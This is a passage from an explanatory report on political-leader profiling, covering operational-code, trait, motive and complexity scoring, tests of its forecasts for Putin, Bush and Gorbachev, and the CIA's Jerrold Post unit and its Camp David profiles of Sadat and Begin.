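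Other parts of Dyson and Parent's account fit the 2022 invasion of Ukraine less well. They expected violence when disorder threatened, as in 2014, when protests drove out Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych. No comparable upheaval occurred in Kyiv in the months before the invasion. The massive military buildup also looks more like a planned move than a reaction to a sudden opportunity.

Both points can be answered. Putin may have feared losing Ukraine slowly, and an opportunist can prepare for months if he thinks the moment is favorable. Polianskii's *Inside Vladimir Putin's hall of mirrors* uses Russian elites' statements to argue that they believed they had the upper hand over the West and expected it to back down. If so, Putin was exploiting what he took to be a weakness, as an opportunist would.

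The profile's main weakness as a prediction is that it fits either outcome. Dyson and Parent could have cited Putin's mainstream beliefs if he had left Ukraine alone after 2016, and could cite his fear of chaos and willingness to use force when he invaded. They gave no date, event or probability, and they wrote that an opportunist's behavior is by definition hard to predict without knowing the exact circumstances. They were describing Putin rather than forecasting his actions, but this means the invasion is not evidence for or against the profile. Guessing that Putin would repeat what he had done in Georgia and Crimea pointed at least as clearly toward another attack.

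Dyson and Parent could have made a more testable forecast, such as that Putin would use force against a neighbor within a year if its pro-Russian government fell, and would not do so otherwise. The second half of that forecast would have failed in 2022, and analysts would have learned something about how much of Putin's conduct the fear of disorder explains.

### Scoring Putin after the invasion

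Since 2022, researchers have returned to Putin's words to explain his decision to invade Ukraine. Terkulova (2023) used trait analysis in *Leadership style and foreign policy*. Within weeks of the invasion, Thiers applied operational code analysis in *The psychology of war*. He compared two speeches from February 21 and 23, 2022, with Dyson and Parent's results for 2000 to 2016.

Thiers reports a drastic change. Putin now described other actors as more hostile and was less confident of reaching his goals. He saw the future as less predictable and less within his control. His strategy had turned from cooperation to conflict, with fewer promises and more threats and punishments. Thiers concludes that Putin felt increasingly threatened and had come to believe that hostility was the best reply, perhaps a lesson he drew from years of rivalry with the West.

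This explanation came after the event, and the comparison behind it exaggerates how much Putin changed. Two speeches he gave about Ukraine when he was about to attack it are compared with his average over 16 years and 13 topics, which includes friendly remarks about China. A fair baseline would be his earlier speeches about Ukraine and the West, which were already much more hostile than his average by 2014. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from a change in his beliefs and how much from the subject.

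The low score for control (P-4) is open to the same doubt, because P-4 depends heavily on the topic and a leader who justifies a war lists what others have done to his country. The Russian leaders Polianskii describes, who thought they had the advantage over the West, sound more confident than Putin does in Thiers's account. Putin could have felt both that he was losing control of events and that the West would not fight, but the speeches alone can't show whether he did.

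Thiers chose the two speeches because Putin stated his intentions openly in them, after Moscow had repeatedly denied that it would invade. That is a good reason to study them, but they gave little warning. The official line had been false for months before February 21, and by the time Putin's public statements matched the plan, the invasion was days away and the troops were already in place.

### What would a proper forecasting test need?

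According to *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (2000), the gold standard for judging a statistical model is how accurately it forecasts cases that were not used to build it. A model fits the cases it was built on too well, because it fits their chance features as well as any real pattern. Kazazis's 0.606 comes from the same 555 cases that were used to set the model's weights, so the model would probably be less accurate on new cases.

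A test of operational codes would start with an unambiguous outcome, such as whether a leader's government will use military force against another state in the next 12 months. The researcher would choose the software and the norm group in advance and score only speeches given before that period. The researcher would then build two models on older data, say up to 2010. The first would use the state's power, its rivalries, and whether it used force the year before, all of which an analyst knows without a profile. The second would add the leader's scores. Both would forecast the years after 2010, and the researcher would conclude that the scores help predict the use of force only if the second model was more accurate.

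The division by date matters because, if the researcher assigned years to the two sets at random, data on Putin from 2014 might help build the model and data on him from 2015 might test it. The model could then predict correctly by identifying Putin's data, without having learned anything about beliefs. Reserving all the data on some leaders for testing would be stricter, since governments most want a forecast for a leader who has just taken power.

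The forecasts should be probabilities, which a researcher can grade with the Brier score. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − result)²

Lower scores are better. In the same invented set of 100 tense disputes, 5 end in war. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives every dispute a 5 percent chance of war and scores 0.0475. A profiler gives a 30 percent chance to ten disputes, of which three end in war, and a 2 percent chance to the other 90, of which two do. The profiler scores about 0.041, roughly 15 percent better. A yes-or-no count would show no difference between the two, because neither ever puts the chance of war above 50 percent.

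The data for such a test already exist. Schafer and Lambert's *Leader-Years* provides scores for 561 combinations of leader and year that meet PsyCL's minimum of 4,000 words. That is enough to study threats or small uses of force, but not wars. If a war began in 5 percent of those leader-years, researchers would have only 28 cases for both developing and testing a method. Full-scale invasions of neighbors are rarer still, so a method could pass the test and remain unproven for the decision that governments worry about most.

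Profiles would not face strong competition from other methods of predicting wars between states. *Catching the trigger*, from the Dutch research institute HCSS, reports that models using news events had predicted conflicts in Africa well but had not had the same success with wars between states. If a leader's beliefs carry information that troop numbers and news reports lack, profiles could improve predictions of these wars.

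At least some researchers with the right data have considered the problem. Smith (2021) lists a 2017 conference paper, written with Clayton Besaw and PsyCL's co-creator Joshua Lambert, on the out-of-sample accuracy of models of interstate conflict. The title does not show whether the models included operational codes. Kazazis's thesis uses speeches that came before the decisions. To test prediction, it would need only a set of cases held back for testing and a comparison model without the leaders' beliefs.

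## What do trait and motive measures add, and did their forecasts hold?

Operational code scores describe leaders' beliefs about politics, not how they work or what they want. The scores might barely separate two presidents who both consider a neighboring state hostile, even if one invites dissenting advice and waits while the other fires the dissenters and mobilizes the army. The psychologists Margaret Hermann and David Winter devised ways to score working style and motives from speech. Both served on the panel that advised Post's unit at the CIA, according to *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*.

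### Seven traits and eight styles

Hermann's Leadership Trait Analysis (LTA) mainly uses leaders' interview answers. For each trait, a coder or program finds every word of a certain kind and calculates the percentage that meet a condition. Suppose a president tells a reporter, "I warned our treacherous neighbors that our brave people will certainly finish the plan, and the United Nations agreed."

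| Trait | What the coder counts | Score for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's ability to control events | Verbs in which the speaker's side plans or starts an action, out of all verbs | "Warned" and "finish," but not "agreed": 2/3 = 67% |
| Need for power | Verbs in which the speaker's side tries to gain, keep or restore power, out of all verbs | "Warned": 1/3 = 33% |
| Self-confidence | Uses of "I," "me" or "my" that show the speaker taking the lead, holding authority or receiving praise | "I": 1/1 = 100% |
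| Conceptual complexity | Words that allow for nuance, out of these plus words that express certainty | Only "certainly": 0/1 = 0% |
| Task focus | Words about getting things done, out of these plus words about relationships and feelings | "Plan": 1/1 = 100% |
| Ingroup bias | References to the speaker's own group that praise it, stress its strength or defend its honor | "Our brave people": 1/1 = 100% |
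| Distrust of others | References to other people and groups that express suspicion | The neighbors, but not the United Nations: 1/2 = 50% |

As with operational codes, scores from a single sentence are extreme, and any score needs a norm group for comparison. The trait measure of belief in control and the operational code's P-4 both depend on how often the speaker's own side acts, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

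Hermann combines the traits to describe how a leader is likely to govern. A leader who is high in both belief in control and need for power tends to challenge constraints, such as a reluctant parliament, and one who is low in both tends to respect them. Openness to information depends on complexity and self-confidence. Leaders who are high in both count as open, and those who are low in both count as closed. Otherwise, a leader is open if complexity is the higher of the two. Task focus shows whether the leader cares more about solving problems or about keeping people together. The answers produce eight styles:

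| | Closed, task | Closed, relationships | Open, task | Open, relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges constraints | Expansionistic | Evangelistic | Actively independent | Directive |
| Respects constraints | Incremental | Influential | Opportunistic | Collegial |

Ingroup bias and distrust complete the picture by showing how threatening the leader finds the rest of the world.

In *Profiling the President*, White classifies Donald Trump as expansionistic, with low complexity, a high need for power, deep mistrust and strong ingroup bias. She cites earlier research in which such leaders were more likely to enter armed conflicts and to blame outsiders for problems at home. But she uses the profile to explain four policies that Trump had already adopted, so her study does not test a forecast.

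In *A leadership trait analysis of U.S. vice president JD Vance*, presented at a conference in July 2026, Immelman and Heck (2026) tried to anticipate how Vance would lead in a high executive role. They rated him high on six of the traits and moderately high on complexity, which made him "actively independent," a leader who challenges constraints but is moderately open to information. This label depends heavily on the complexity rating, because a low rating would have put him in the same expansionistic category as Trump under Hermann's scheme.

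Immelman and Heck rated Vance from biographical material and media reports, using an inventory they had built for the study, rather than counting his words. This method avoids the problem of speechwriters and takes account of what Vance has done. But they can't compare his ratings directly with Hermann's word-based norms, and a reputation that journalists have exaggerated could end up in the profile as a trait.

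Immelman has made at least one forecast that was easy to check. In August 2000 the College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University (2000) announced his prediction that George W. Bush would beat Al Gore by a double-digit margin, based on how the candidates' perceived personalities appealed to voters. Bush lost the popular vote by about half a percentage point and won the presidency in the Electoral College. The *Election 2000 Reporters' Tipsheet* from Immelman's research group, the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, described such predictions as hypotheses to test against outcomes, and this one failed. Few forecasts in this field are specific enough to fail so clearly. The failure is weak evidence about LTA, however, because Hermann did not design LTA to predict elections.

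Better evidence that traits matter comes from arguments inside governments. In 1978 Lloyd Etheredge had judges rate American presidents and foreign policy advisers from biographies with the names hidden. He then looked at disagreements among these men between 1898 and 1968. Those rated as dominant tended to argue for threats or force, and the extraverts favored cooperation with the Soviet Union. Because people on opposite sides of an argument face the same situation, the situation alone can't explain why they disagree. But the biographers knew which side each man had taken, and may have described the hawks as domineering for that reason.

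### Power, affiliation and war

Winter's method measures what leaders want. His coders look for images of three motives: achievement (concern with excellence), affiliation (concern with warm relations) and power (concern with prestige or having an impact on others). "We will build the finest railways in the world" would count as achievement, "our peoples are old friends" as affiliation, and "they will learn to respect our flag" as power. Coders must first reach agreement above 0.85 with expert scoring on practice texts.

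The result is a number of images per 1,000 words, which Winter converts to a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The first President Bush's inaugural address in 1989 had 10.81 affiliation images per 1,000 words. The average for 36 presidents was 3.44 and the standard deviation 2.23, so Bush was 3.3 standard deviations above average:

50 + 10 × (10.81 − 3.44) / 2.23 = 83

This was the highest affiliation score of any president from George Washington to Bill Clinton. Bush's power score was 54, close to average.

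The choice of norm group can reverse a result here too. Winter scored interviews that the businessman Ross Perot gave before his 1992 presidential campaign and Perot's later announcement that he was reentering the race. The raw achievement scores were about the same, but the interviews scored very high compared with world leaders' interviews, while the announcement scored below average compared with other candidates' announcements.

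Across the presidents, power imagery in the first inaugural address correlated at 0.52 with whether the country entered a war, and accounted for about 27 percent of the variation. Most of these speeches came before the war in question, so the fighting can't explain their language. Exceptions include Lincoln, who spoke in March 1861 after seven states had declared that they were leaving the Union. Power imagery also correlated at 0.40 with historians' ratings of greatness. Achievement had almost no relation to war, but Winter said in the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* that it is a handicap in politics without a strong power motive. He named Jimmy Carter among the presidents whose ambitions the political process had frustrated.

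Winter also scored speeches and messages to study how the balance of motives changes before a war. In the speeches with which British monarchs open Parliament, power imagery rose and affiliation imagery fell in the years before Britain entered a war, compared with years when it stayed at peace. The same happened in the messages between Britain and Germany as the July 1914 crisis escalated. In the letters and statements of Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully, power imagery fell and affiliation imagery rose.

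It is encouraging that the pattern appears in such different documents, but July 1914 and October 1962 are only two crises. The presidential data support only half of the pattern. If affiliation restrained leaders, it should have correlated negatively with entering a war, but the correlation was positive (0.16). A change in imagery during a crisis may also reflect decisions the government has already made more than the leader's lasting motives.

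In one study, a panel of experts rated 22 political leaders from southern Africa on their support for armed conflict. Leaders who used more power imagery in interviews were much more likely to be rated as supporters. The experts' direct ratings of each leader's power motive, however, were almost unrelated to their ratings of support for conflict (r = 0.14). The imagery therefore measured something that the experts' general impressions of power-seeking did not. But the sample included exiled guerrilla leaders, who had good reason to talk about power and whom any expert would have rated as supporters of armed conflict.

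### Simpler thinking before an attack

Integrative complexity, a measure that Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock brought to the study of leaders, scores how a person reasons rather than what the person believes or wants. Trained readers grade passages from 1 to 7. A passage that admits only one view, such as "they understand nothing but force," gets a 1. One that recognizes more than one view without connecting them, such as "force might deter them, but it might also unite them," gets a 3. Higher scores require the speaker to relate the views, for example by explaining when force would deter and when it would unite. Hermann's complexity score, by contrast, comes from counting single words.

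Most political speech scores low. Winter (2011), in *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?*, cites an average of 2.12 for Barack Obama's radio addresses, second to Kennedy's 2.18 among presidents since the Second World War.

Suedfeld and Tetlock found lower complexity in the crises that led to war in 1914 and 1950 than in three that ended peacefully: Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962. With a colleague, they then scored 30 years of United Nations speeches on the Middle East. Complexity fell significantly before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. It also fell in 1976, when no war followed.

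In 1988 Suedfeld and Bluck examined nine surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor. The attackers' complexity fell at some point between three months and several weeks before the attack, while their targets' complexity rose during the last month. They suggest that the attacker was hardening its position as the target tried harder to understand the other side. If they are right, complexity could give a warning that belief scores do not. A government planning a surprise can keep its tone friendly, but it may not think to imitate the reasoning of someone who is still undecided.

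The evidence on Pearl Harbor is mixed. An earlier study by Levi and Tetlock scored internal Japanese documents and diplomatic messages to the United States, and found no decline in the last months of 1941. An average over nine attacks can show a drop even if one of the nine does not, so an analyst watching a single country can't count on seeing a drop before an attack.

Studying only attacks also leaves out false alarms. If complexity dropped before 80 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of quiet months, and an attack came in 1 percent of months, only about 7 percent of the drops would precede an attack. A drop might then justify a closer look at troop movements but not a mobilization.

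### Grading the Bush and Gorbachev profiles

Winter, Hermann, Stephen Walker and the psychiatrist Walter Weintraub combined their methods in a 1991 profile of the first President Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev. Weintraub's method used grammar to detect qualities such as anger and impulsiveness. That same year, the four published a follow-up on their own predictions, which few profilers have done.

The table sets the main expectations, including the personality types that Hermann derived from her trait scores, against what the two men did.

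| Expectation | What happened | Why it is hard to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bush is a peacemaker who is not prone to seek political ends through war. | He improved relations with Moscow, but invaded Panama in December 1989 and went to war with Iraq in January 1991. | The follow-up treats the Gulf War as consistent with the profile as a whole. |
| Bush is impulsive and reacts with anger when someone he sees as unlike himself threatens him. | After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he prepared for more than five months and then attacked. | The war fits the anger, but the long preparation does not fit the impulsiveness. |
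| Bush is a mediator who tries to reconcile differences (Hermann). | He assembled a broad coalition against Iraq. | A coalition for war counts as mediation only on a generous reading. |
| Gorbachev will use any means and accept any help to improve his country (Hermann). | He pursued radical reforms and sought Western help. He survived a coup in August 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. | There is no date or measure for "improve," so even the country's collapse does not count as a miss. |

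In response to the Gulf War, the follow-up argued that forecasts from personality have to be conditional, because nobody can foresee the situations a leader will face. It described Bush as peaceful unless someone threatening and unfamiliar provoked him, as Saddam Hussein did. Evidence from before the war supported this explanation. Laboratory studies had found that people with a strong affiliation motive are friendly toward those they see as similar but can become defensive and hostile under threat, and Bush's inaugural address had the highest affiliation score on record.

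But the four researchers had not specified what would count as a threat, or whom Bush would regard as unlike himself. When he went to war with Iraq, they cited the anger they had predicted, but they could have cited their description of him as a peacemaker if he had relied on sanctions. They also judged the forecast's accuracy themselves, and in a later review Winter called the results for Bush, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan a "striking confirmation" of Hermann's model. The journal published the forecast months after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, so its readers could not check it in advance.

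Other evidence on Bush only partly supports the profile. He began his dealings with Gorbachev by pausing to study the situation, which the Miller Center's *George H. W. Bush* attributes to instinctive caution. His caution toward Gorbachev and his use of force against Saddam and Panama's Manuel Noriega would fit a man who turns hostile only toward threatening strangers. But they would equally fit a president who fights weak countries and avoids war with a nuclear superpower, as most presidents would.

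The Council on Foreign Relations emphasizes that Gorbachev refused to use force to save either the Soviet position in Eastern Europe or his own position at home. An analyst who took "any means" literally would have expected him to use force. Hermann could reply that repression would not have improved the country, but then the forecast depends on knowing what Gorbachev considered an improvement.

The coup also shows that a profile of one leader leaves out the people around him. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sovietologists' Record Mixed but CIA Nominee Is on the Money* (1991) reports that Alexander Yakovlev, a former aide to Gorbachev, left the Communist Party on a Friday, warning that hard-liners were preparing a coup, and that it began the following Monday. Yakovlev knew the people around Gorbachev, and the coup depended more on their decisions than on Gorbachev's character.

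### Can a broad trait predict a single act?

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel challenged the assumption behind all these profiles, that people behave consistently across situations. Reviewing decades of research in *Personality and Assessment*, he found that the correlation between people's trait scores and what they did in a particular situation seldom exceeded about 0.3. In one study from the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another. Mischel's objection applies to any broad score, including those from the personality questionnaires that researchers now give to AI models.

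Defenders of traits replied that a single act is a poor measure of anything, because mood, luck and circumstances all affect it. Averaging many acts lets these influences cancel out. If any two of a person's acts correlate at r, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate sets of n acts is:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between single acts is 0.2, one act barely predicts another. The correlation rises to 0.56 between averages of five acts and 0.83 between averages of 20. A trait can therefore be a good guide to how someone usually behaves without reliably predicting what they will do on a given day.

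This fits the evidence on leaders. Winter's correlation of 0.52 concerns whether a president entered a war at any time in office, which depends on many decisions over several years. When Kazazis used presidents' beliefs to predict single decisions to use force, the predictions were barely better than guessing. Averaging helps a government judge whether the next four years will be tense, but not whether an army will cross the border this month.

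Mischel later gave a different answer, arguing with Yuichi Shoda in 1995 that people are consistent within each type of situation. The evidence came partly from observations of children at a summer camp. One child was regularly aggressive when other children teased him but not when adults warned him, and another showed the reverse. Their overall levels of aggression could be the same, yet each had a stable "if-then" pattern of responding to particular situations.

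A hypothetical example shows why this matters for forecasting. Two presidents have each been in 100 disputes, half with weaker states and half with stronger ones.

| | Threats against weaker states | Threats against stronger states | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| President A | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
| President B | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 30 of 100 |

A trait score based on the average would be the same for A and B. But the better forecast for the next dispute with a weaker state is a 50 percent chance of a threat from A and 10 percent from B.

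If-then patterns are harder to find in leaders than in children at camp. A child may be teased many times in a summer, but a president may see a foreign army overrun a friendly state only once. The analyst also has to define the situations beforehand. Otherwise, when a leader profiled as a peacemaker goes to war, the analyst can explain the failure away by adding an exception for times when the leader feels threatened. The approach is most practical for events that recur, such as border incidents, tariff threats and invitations to talks. An analyst could work out a leader's pattern from the first half of the record and then check whether it predicts the second half better than the leader's overall average does.

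## How did the CIA profile foreign leaders under Jerrold Post?

Trait and motive scores show how one leader differs from many others, but a president about to negotiate usually also wants to know what shaped the other leader, what makes that leader resist, and what has led that leader to make concessions before. For two decades, Jerrold Post's unit at the CIA wrote profiles to answer such questions. The unit modeled them on a secret wartime study of Adolf Hitler, and they resembled a psychiatrist's case history more than a table of scores.

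### From Hitler to Khrushchev

In the spring of 1943, William Donovan, the head of the OSS, asked Walter Langer what kind of man Hitler was, how he behaved with his associates, and what he might do if the war turned against him. An earlier wartime study had covered Hitler's love of Wagner and the circus, his sex life, and the way he staged his speeches. In a chapter of *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, Post calls this material interesting but doubts that a policymaker could have used it, and he thinks this may be why Donovan wanted another study.

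Langer was a psychoanalyst and approached Hitler much as he would a patient. Three researchers with psychoanalytic training searched the literature in the New York Public Library while Langer interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler. He then described Hitler from four points of view: as Hitler believed himself to be, as the German people knew him, as his associates knew him, and as he knew himself. Comparing these views helped Langer separate what Hitler staged for the public from what he seemed driven to do. Langer then reconstructed Hitler's inner conflicts and predicted his behavior.

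Langer looked for what Hitler believed, whether or not it was true. A rumor held that Hitler's father was the illegitimate son of a Rothschild, from a Jewish family that had employed Hitler's grandmother as a maid. Langer mainly needed to know whether Hitler feared it was true. This is sensible, because a leader acts on a false belief as readily as on a true one. But nobody could ask Hitler, so this part of the study rests on inference from what he did and said.

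The CIA tried a different approach in 1960, when it brought together about twenty psychiatrists, psychologists and physicians to assess the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. They studied films, speeches and interviews, and described how he behaved in office instead of searching his childhood for causes. They judged him "hypomanic," meaning persistently energetic and excitable, and saw him as an optimistic opportunist who could act on impulse. Bryant Wedge, a psychiatrist on the panel, summarized the findings in a memo for John F. Kennedy before the Vienna summit of 1961, but never learned who read it. Wedge advised that Khrushchev could tolerate disagreement but that trying to win him over was pointless, and suggested how to deal with him when he became unreasonable. A negotiator could use this advice without accepting any theory about Khrushchev's unconscious.

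### The Center and its customers

In the spring of 1965, Post was finishing his second year at the National Institute of Mental Health and had a position waiting at Harvard Medical School. Over lunch, a friend from medical school offered him the chance to start a trial program assessing foreign leaders for senior officials. Post planned to spend two years at the CIA but stayed for 21.

The program began in the psychiatric staff of the agency's medical office. Officials liked its early work, so the CIA moved it to the directorate that produces finished intelligence, where it became the Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. Early on, Post found that his clinical training was not enough, because a psychiatrist's case study is meant to diagnose an illness. Most political leaders are psychologically normal, and Post thought severe mental illness would prevent a leader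 from staying in power for long.

Post also resisted the habit of calling hostile leaders madmen. In Brookings' *Jerrold Post*, a former CIA colleague recalls Post's view that Saddam Hussein and Iran's Ayatollah Khomeini were predictable to anyone who understood their cultures and lives. Some people at the agency objected that Post had never examined Saddam in person.

The Center's lead analysts had doctorates or medical training in fields including psychiatry, psychology, anthropology, political science and history. Post regularly paired a psychologist or psychiatrist with an expert on the leader's region, which reduced the risk that an analyst would mistake a local custom for a personal quirk.

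The main customers were the president, the secretaries of state and defense, and the National Security Council staff. They used profiles to prepare for summits, manage crises and support longer-range intelligence estimates. A thorough study took time, so the Center regularly asked its customers which leaders, including rising ones, interested them most. Their answers usually differed, but in the summer of 1976 they all agreed for the first time on a top choice, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

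Surveys could not cover every leader in advance, because some came to power suddenly, as in a coup. The Center's staff called them "pop-up" leaders, and sometimes had only a few speeches or a press conference to work with. In these cases, the word-counting methods of Margaret Hermann and others provided a first sketch. Before anyone knew who would succeed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, Hermann also compared the contenders and identified which was likely to be the most rigid and which the most flexible.

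Leaders sometimes died or fell ill while the Center was studying them. One contender to succeed Brezhnev died two weeks after the Center began its research, and Algeria's president fell fatally ill while the Center was drafting his profile. In a footnote to his article on Camp David in the CIA's internal journal, Post listed several such cases and assured readers that the agency was not using personality studies as an alternative to covert action.

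### Building a political personality profile

Post called the Center's main product a political personality profile. The analyst began by drawing two parallel timelines, one of the leader's life and one of the country's history. Together they showed how old the leader was during a war, a revolution or a foreign occupation, and so how the event might have affected the leader.

The analyst then wrote a life history that looked for formative events, heroes, mentors, and early successes and failures. It deliberately varied in detail, covering several years in one sentence and a single afternoon in several pages. One such afternoon came when King Hussein of Jordan was 15. An assassin shot his grandfather, King Abdullah, beside him at a Jerusalem mosque, and a second bullet reportedly struck a medal that Abdullah had given Hussein earlier that day. Post thought this probably contributed to Hussein's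 sense of destiny. That is a plausible guess, but if Hussein had grown up fearful, the shooting could have explained that equally well.

In the character section of a profile, the analyst described the leader's intelligence, judgment, moods, conscience and close relationships, and asked why the leader wanted office: to use power, to enjoy the position, or to earn a place in history. The analyst also looked for the leader's habitual ego defenses, which are ways of avoiding painful feelings or facts, such as attributing one's own hostility to others. Post believed that stress exaggerates these habits, so they should be most useful for predicting behavior in a crisis. He described three patterns that are particularly important in politics.

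| Pattern | Main concern | Use of advice and information | Likely conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissistic | Admiration and success | Gathers flatterers and takes criticism badly | Drops commitments when circumstances change |
| Obsessive-compulsive | Certainty and duty | Gets lost in details | Puts off decisions in a crisis |
| Paranoid | Hidden enemies | Notices evidence of danger and dismisses the rest | Acts early and prefers force to persuasion |

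Post stressed that most leaders mix several personality patterns. He also argued that narcissistic leaders say whatever is useful at the moment, while an obsessive-compulsive leader's words are a better guide to conviction. If so, operational codes scored from speeches should capture the beliefs of obsessive-compulsive leaders more accurately than those of narcissistic ones. Researchers could test this by comparing scores from public and private statements, as Dyson and Raleigh did for Saddam, across leaders whom clinicians had already classified.

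The classification of leaders also needs checking. Post held that well-trained clinicians will reliably recognize the same defenses in the same person. But by his own account, obsessive-compulsive and paranoid people are both rigid, guarded and attentive to detail. An analyst who mistook a paranoid leader for an obsessive-compulsive one would expect hesitation in a crisis, when the paranoid pattern points to an early attack. Having two clinicians classify each leader separately would show how often this happens.

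**Health.** The profile covered energy, drinking, drug use and illness. Post thought that a leader who learns he has little time left may hurry to fulfill old ambitions. He cites the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat and King Hussein of Jordan, who both took new risks for peace with Israel in the early 1990s after serious medical emergencies. The Soviet collapse and the Gulf War had also weakened both men's positions by then, which gave them political reasons to take those risks.

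**Beliefs.** The analyst described the leader's worldview and identified the issues on which character was likely to interfere with judgment. Officials could use this to judge which subjects the leader might be persuaded on. Chiang Ching-kuo, the president of Taiwan, was pragmatic about the economy and took advice from leading economists. Post thought Chiang could never be as objective about mainland China, because his political mentor was his father, Chiang Kai-shek, who had lost the mainland to the communists.

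The part of a profile on decision style described how the leader planned, negotiated and reacted in a crisis, and whether the people around the leader could disagree openly.

**Outlook.** In the last part, meant for the policymaker, the analyst estimated which way character would sway the leader's decisions on each current issue and predicted how the leader would get on with particular rivals and foreign counterparts. Post considered the leader's past responses in similar circumstances the best basis for such predictions, other things being equal. In effect, the analyst was looking for the if-then patterns that Mischel and Shoda described.

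### Talking to people who had met the leader

The Center read secret reports, press profiles and biographies. It found even flattering authorized biographies useful, because comparing them with unauthorized ones showed how the leader wanted to appear. Post (1979) wrote in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* that the richest material came from debriefing officials and private citizens who had spent time with the leader.

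Diplomats had often noticed much that they never wrote down. An ambassador would report on a government's economic plans or weapons purchases, but not on how its president reacted to bad news. The most revealing talks were often so sensitive that few people saw any record of them, and when a new administration took over, departing officials took their impressions with them. The Center's analysts asked about those impressions directly. For the Middle East, they repeatedly interviewed Americans who had taken part in Henry Kissinger's "shuttle diplomacy" between Arab capitals and Israel in the 1970s.

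Witnesses like these can partly make up for the weakness of public speeches as evidence, because they saw leaders outside their speeches. But they were not neutral, since they were mostly Americans who had met the leader while trying to get something. Colleagues who had compared notes for years might also all repeat the same impression, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never met each other.

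Post's favorite anecdote about Sadat, which he thought captured Sadat's character, relies on a description by Kissinger, who was flattering him. Hermann Eilts, the American ambassador to Egypt, described a lunch after a breakthrough in negotiations, where Kissinger toasted Sadat's broad vision of history and his refusal to get stuck in petty detail. Sadat credited Kissinger's skill instead, Kissinger praised Sadat's strategic mind, and Sadat's wife sighed, "Oh no, here we go again." The negotiations before the lunch are better evidence of Sadat's character. The two sides had deadlocked over troop numbers and the placement of sensors, and when Kissinger appealed to history, Sadat overruled his own advisers and compromised.

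### Three papers for Camp David

The Center finished its study of Sadat in April 1977, just before his state visit to Washington. It concluded that Sadat saw himself as a grand strategist and would make tactical concessions if he believed he would reach his larger goals. Jimmy Carter read the study on a Friday and asked for one on Shimon Peres by Monday. Peres had just become leader of Israel's Labor Party, and most observers expected him to win the coming election.

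Carter seems to have assumed that the CIA already had such studies prepared. The Center had to start from scratch, and its analysts went back to the shuttle diplomats for more interviews. They were halfway through the first draft of the Peres study when Menachem Begin unexpectedly won the Israeli election, so they put it aside and started one on Begin.

American officials had known Peres well but had hardly dealt with Begin. Begin had, however, published two memoirs. In one, he described arguing with his Soviet jailers over details of Soviet law. The arguments did not help him, and the Center took them as a sign that he could not let an imprecise statement pass. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, later added first-hand observations. The study was ready in July 1977, in time for Begin's first visit to Carter. It left open one major question, which was whether Begin, who had spent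 his life in opposition, could compromise and build a consensus as a national leader.

In November 1977 Sadat flew to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament, and the world's television networks followed him. The Center's analysts thought the attention had inflated his already high opinion of himself. They first called this the "Barbara Walters syndrome," after the American interviewer, and by the summer of 1978 the "Nobel Prize complex." They noticed that he was saying "I" far more often and had begun to speak of "my economy" instead of Egypt's. They also had accounts suggesting that he rejected reports of trouble with his plans, so his inner circle shrank to people who shared his optimism. The rise in "I" is weak evidence by itself, because reporters were asking Sadat about his own journey. The shrinking circle mattered more to a negotiator, because Sadat might not know how strong the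 opposition to a deal was.

Begin kept making provocative remarks, often in reply to reporters. A member of the Center traveled to Israel to update Begin's profile, with particular attention to his growing tendency to oppose whatever others proposed.

In the spring of 1978 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, hosted a dinner for officials who had taken part in Middle East negotiations. The Center had prepared material on how the two leaders dealt with people and problems, leaving policy aside. The guests had a lively discussion about how different the two men were, and one senior official argued that the two should never be in the same room.

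A few months later Carter decided to do so. On a visit to the CIA he interrupted a briefing to ask how the analysts could help, and told them he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat." On August 24 Turner sent him short profiles with a memo, *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin* (Turner, 1978), which dates the discussions to August 16. A notebook of other materials followed on August 31, with a second memo, *Middle East Summit* (Turner, 1978).

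Three CIA offices had worked on the request. One wrote about the leaders' politics, another updated their biographies, and the agency merged both with the Center's psychological profiles. Carter took psychological analyses of both men on vacation to Wyoming and studied them in the evenings after fishing. In his memoirs he listed what he had wanted to know, including the source of their ambition, whom they really trusted, and how they would react to pressure.

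The Center contributed three papers. The first stressed Sadat's growing preoccupation with his role in history and the leverage this gave a negotiator. A mediator could, for example, present a technical concession as necessary for a historic achievement. The second described Begin's increasing rigidity and opposition. The third compared how the two men thought and examined the problems of negotiating with both at once. Sadat hated detail and Begin insisted on it, so Begin could dispute the wording of a broad declaration that pleased Sadat, while a text precise enough for Begin would make Sadat impatient.

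Post says the third paper recommended ways to deal with Sadat and Begin, but he does not list them. In his later account, he credits the paper with influencing how Carter ran the summit, which lasted from September 5 to 17. Carter acted as a go-between and kept direct contact between Sadat and Begin to a minimum. He also brought up Begin's love of detail indirectly, by telling him that Sadat was worried it would crowd out the major issues. Begin answered, "I can handle both." In Post's reading, Carter was attributing his own concern to Sadat.

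It is hard to know how much of this Carter owed to the paper. Any mediator might separate two people who quarrel, and the official at Turner's dinner had suggested much the same thing without a profile. Carter himself praised the profiles warmly, as Carlucci, the CIA's deputy director, recorded in his memo *Briefing Papers for Camp David* (1978).

### When does character weigh most?

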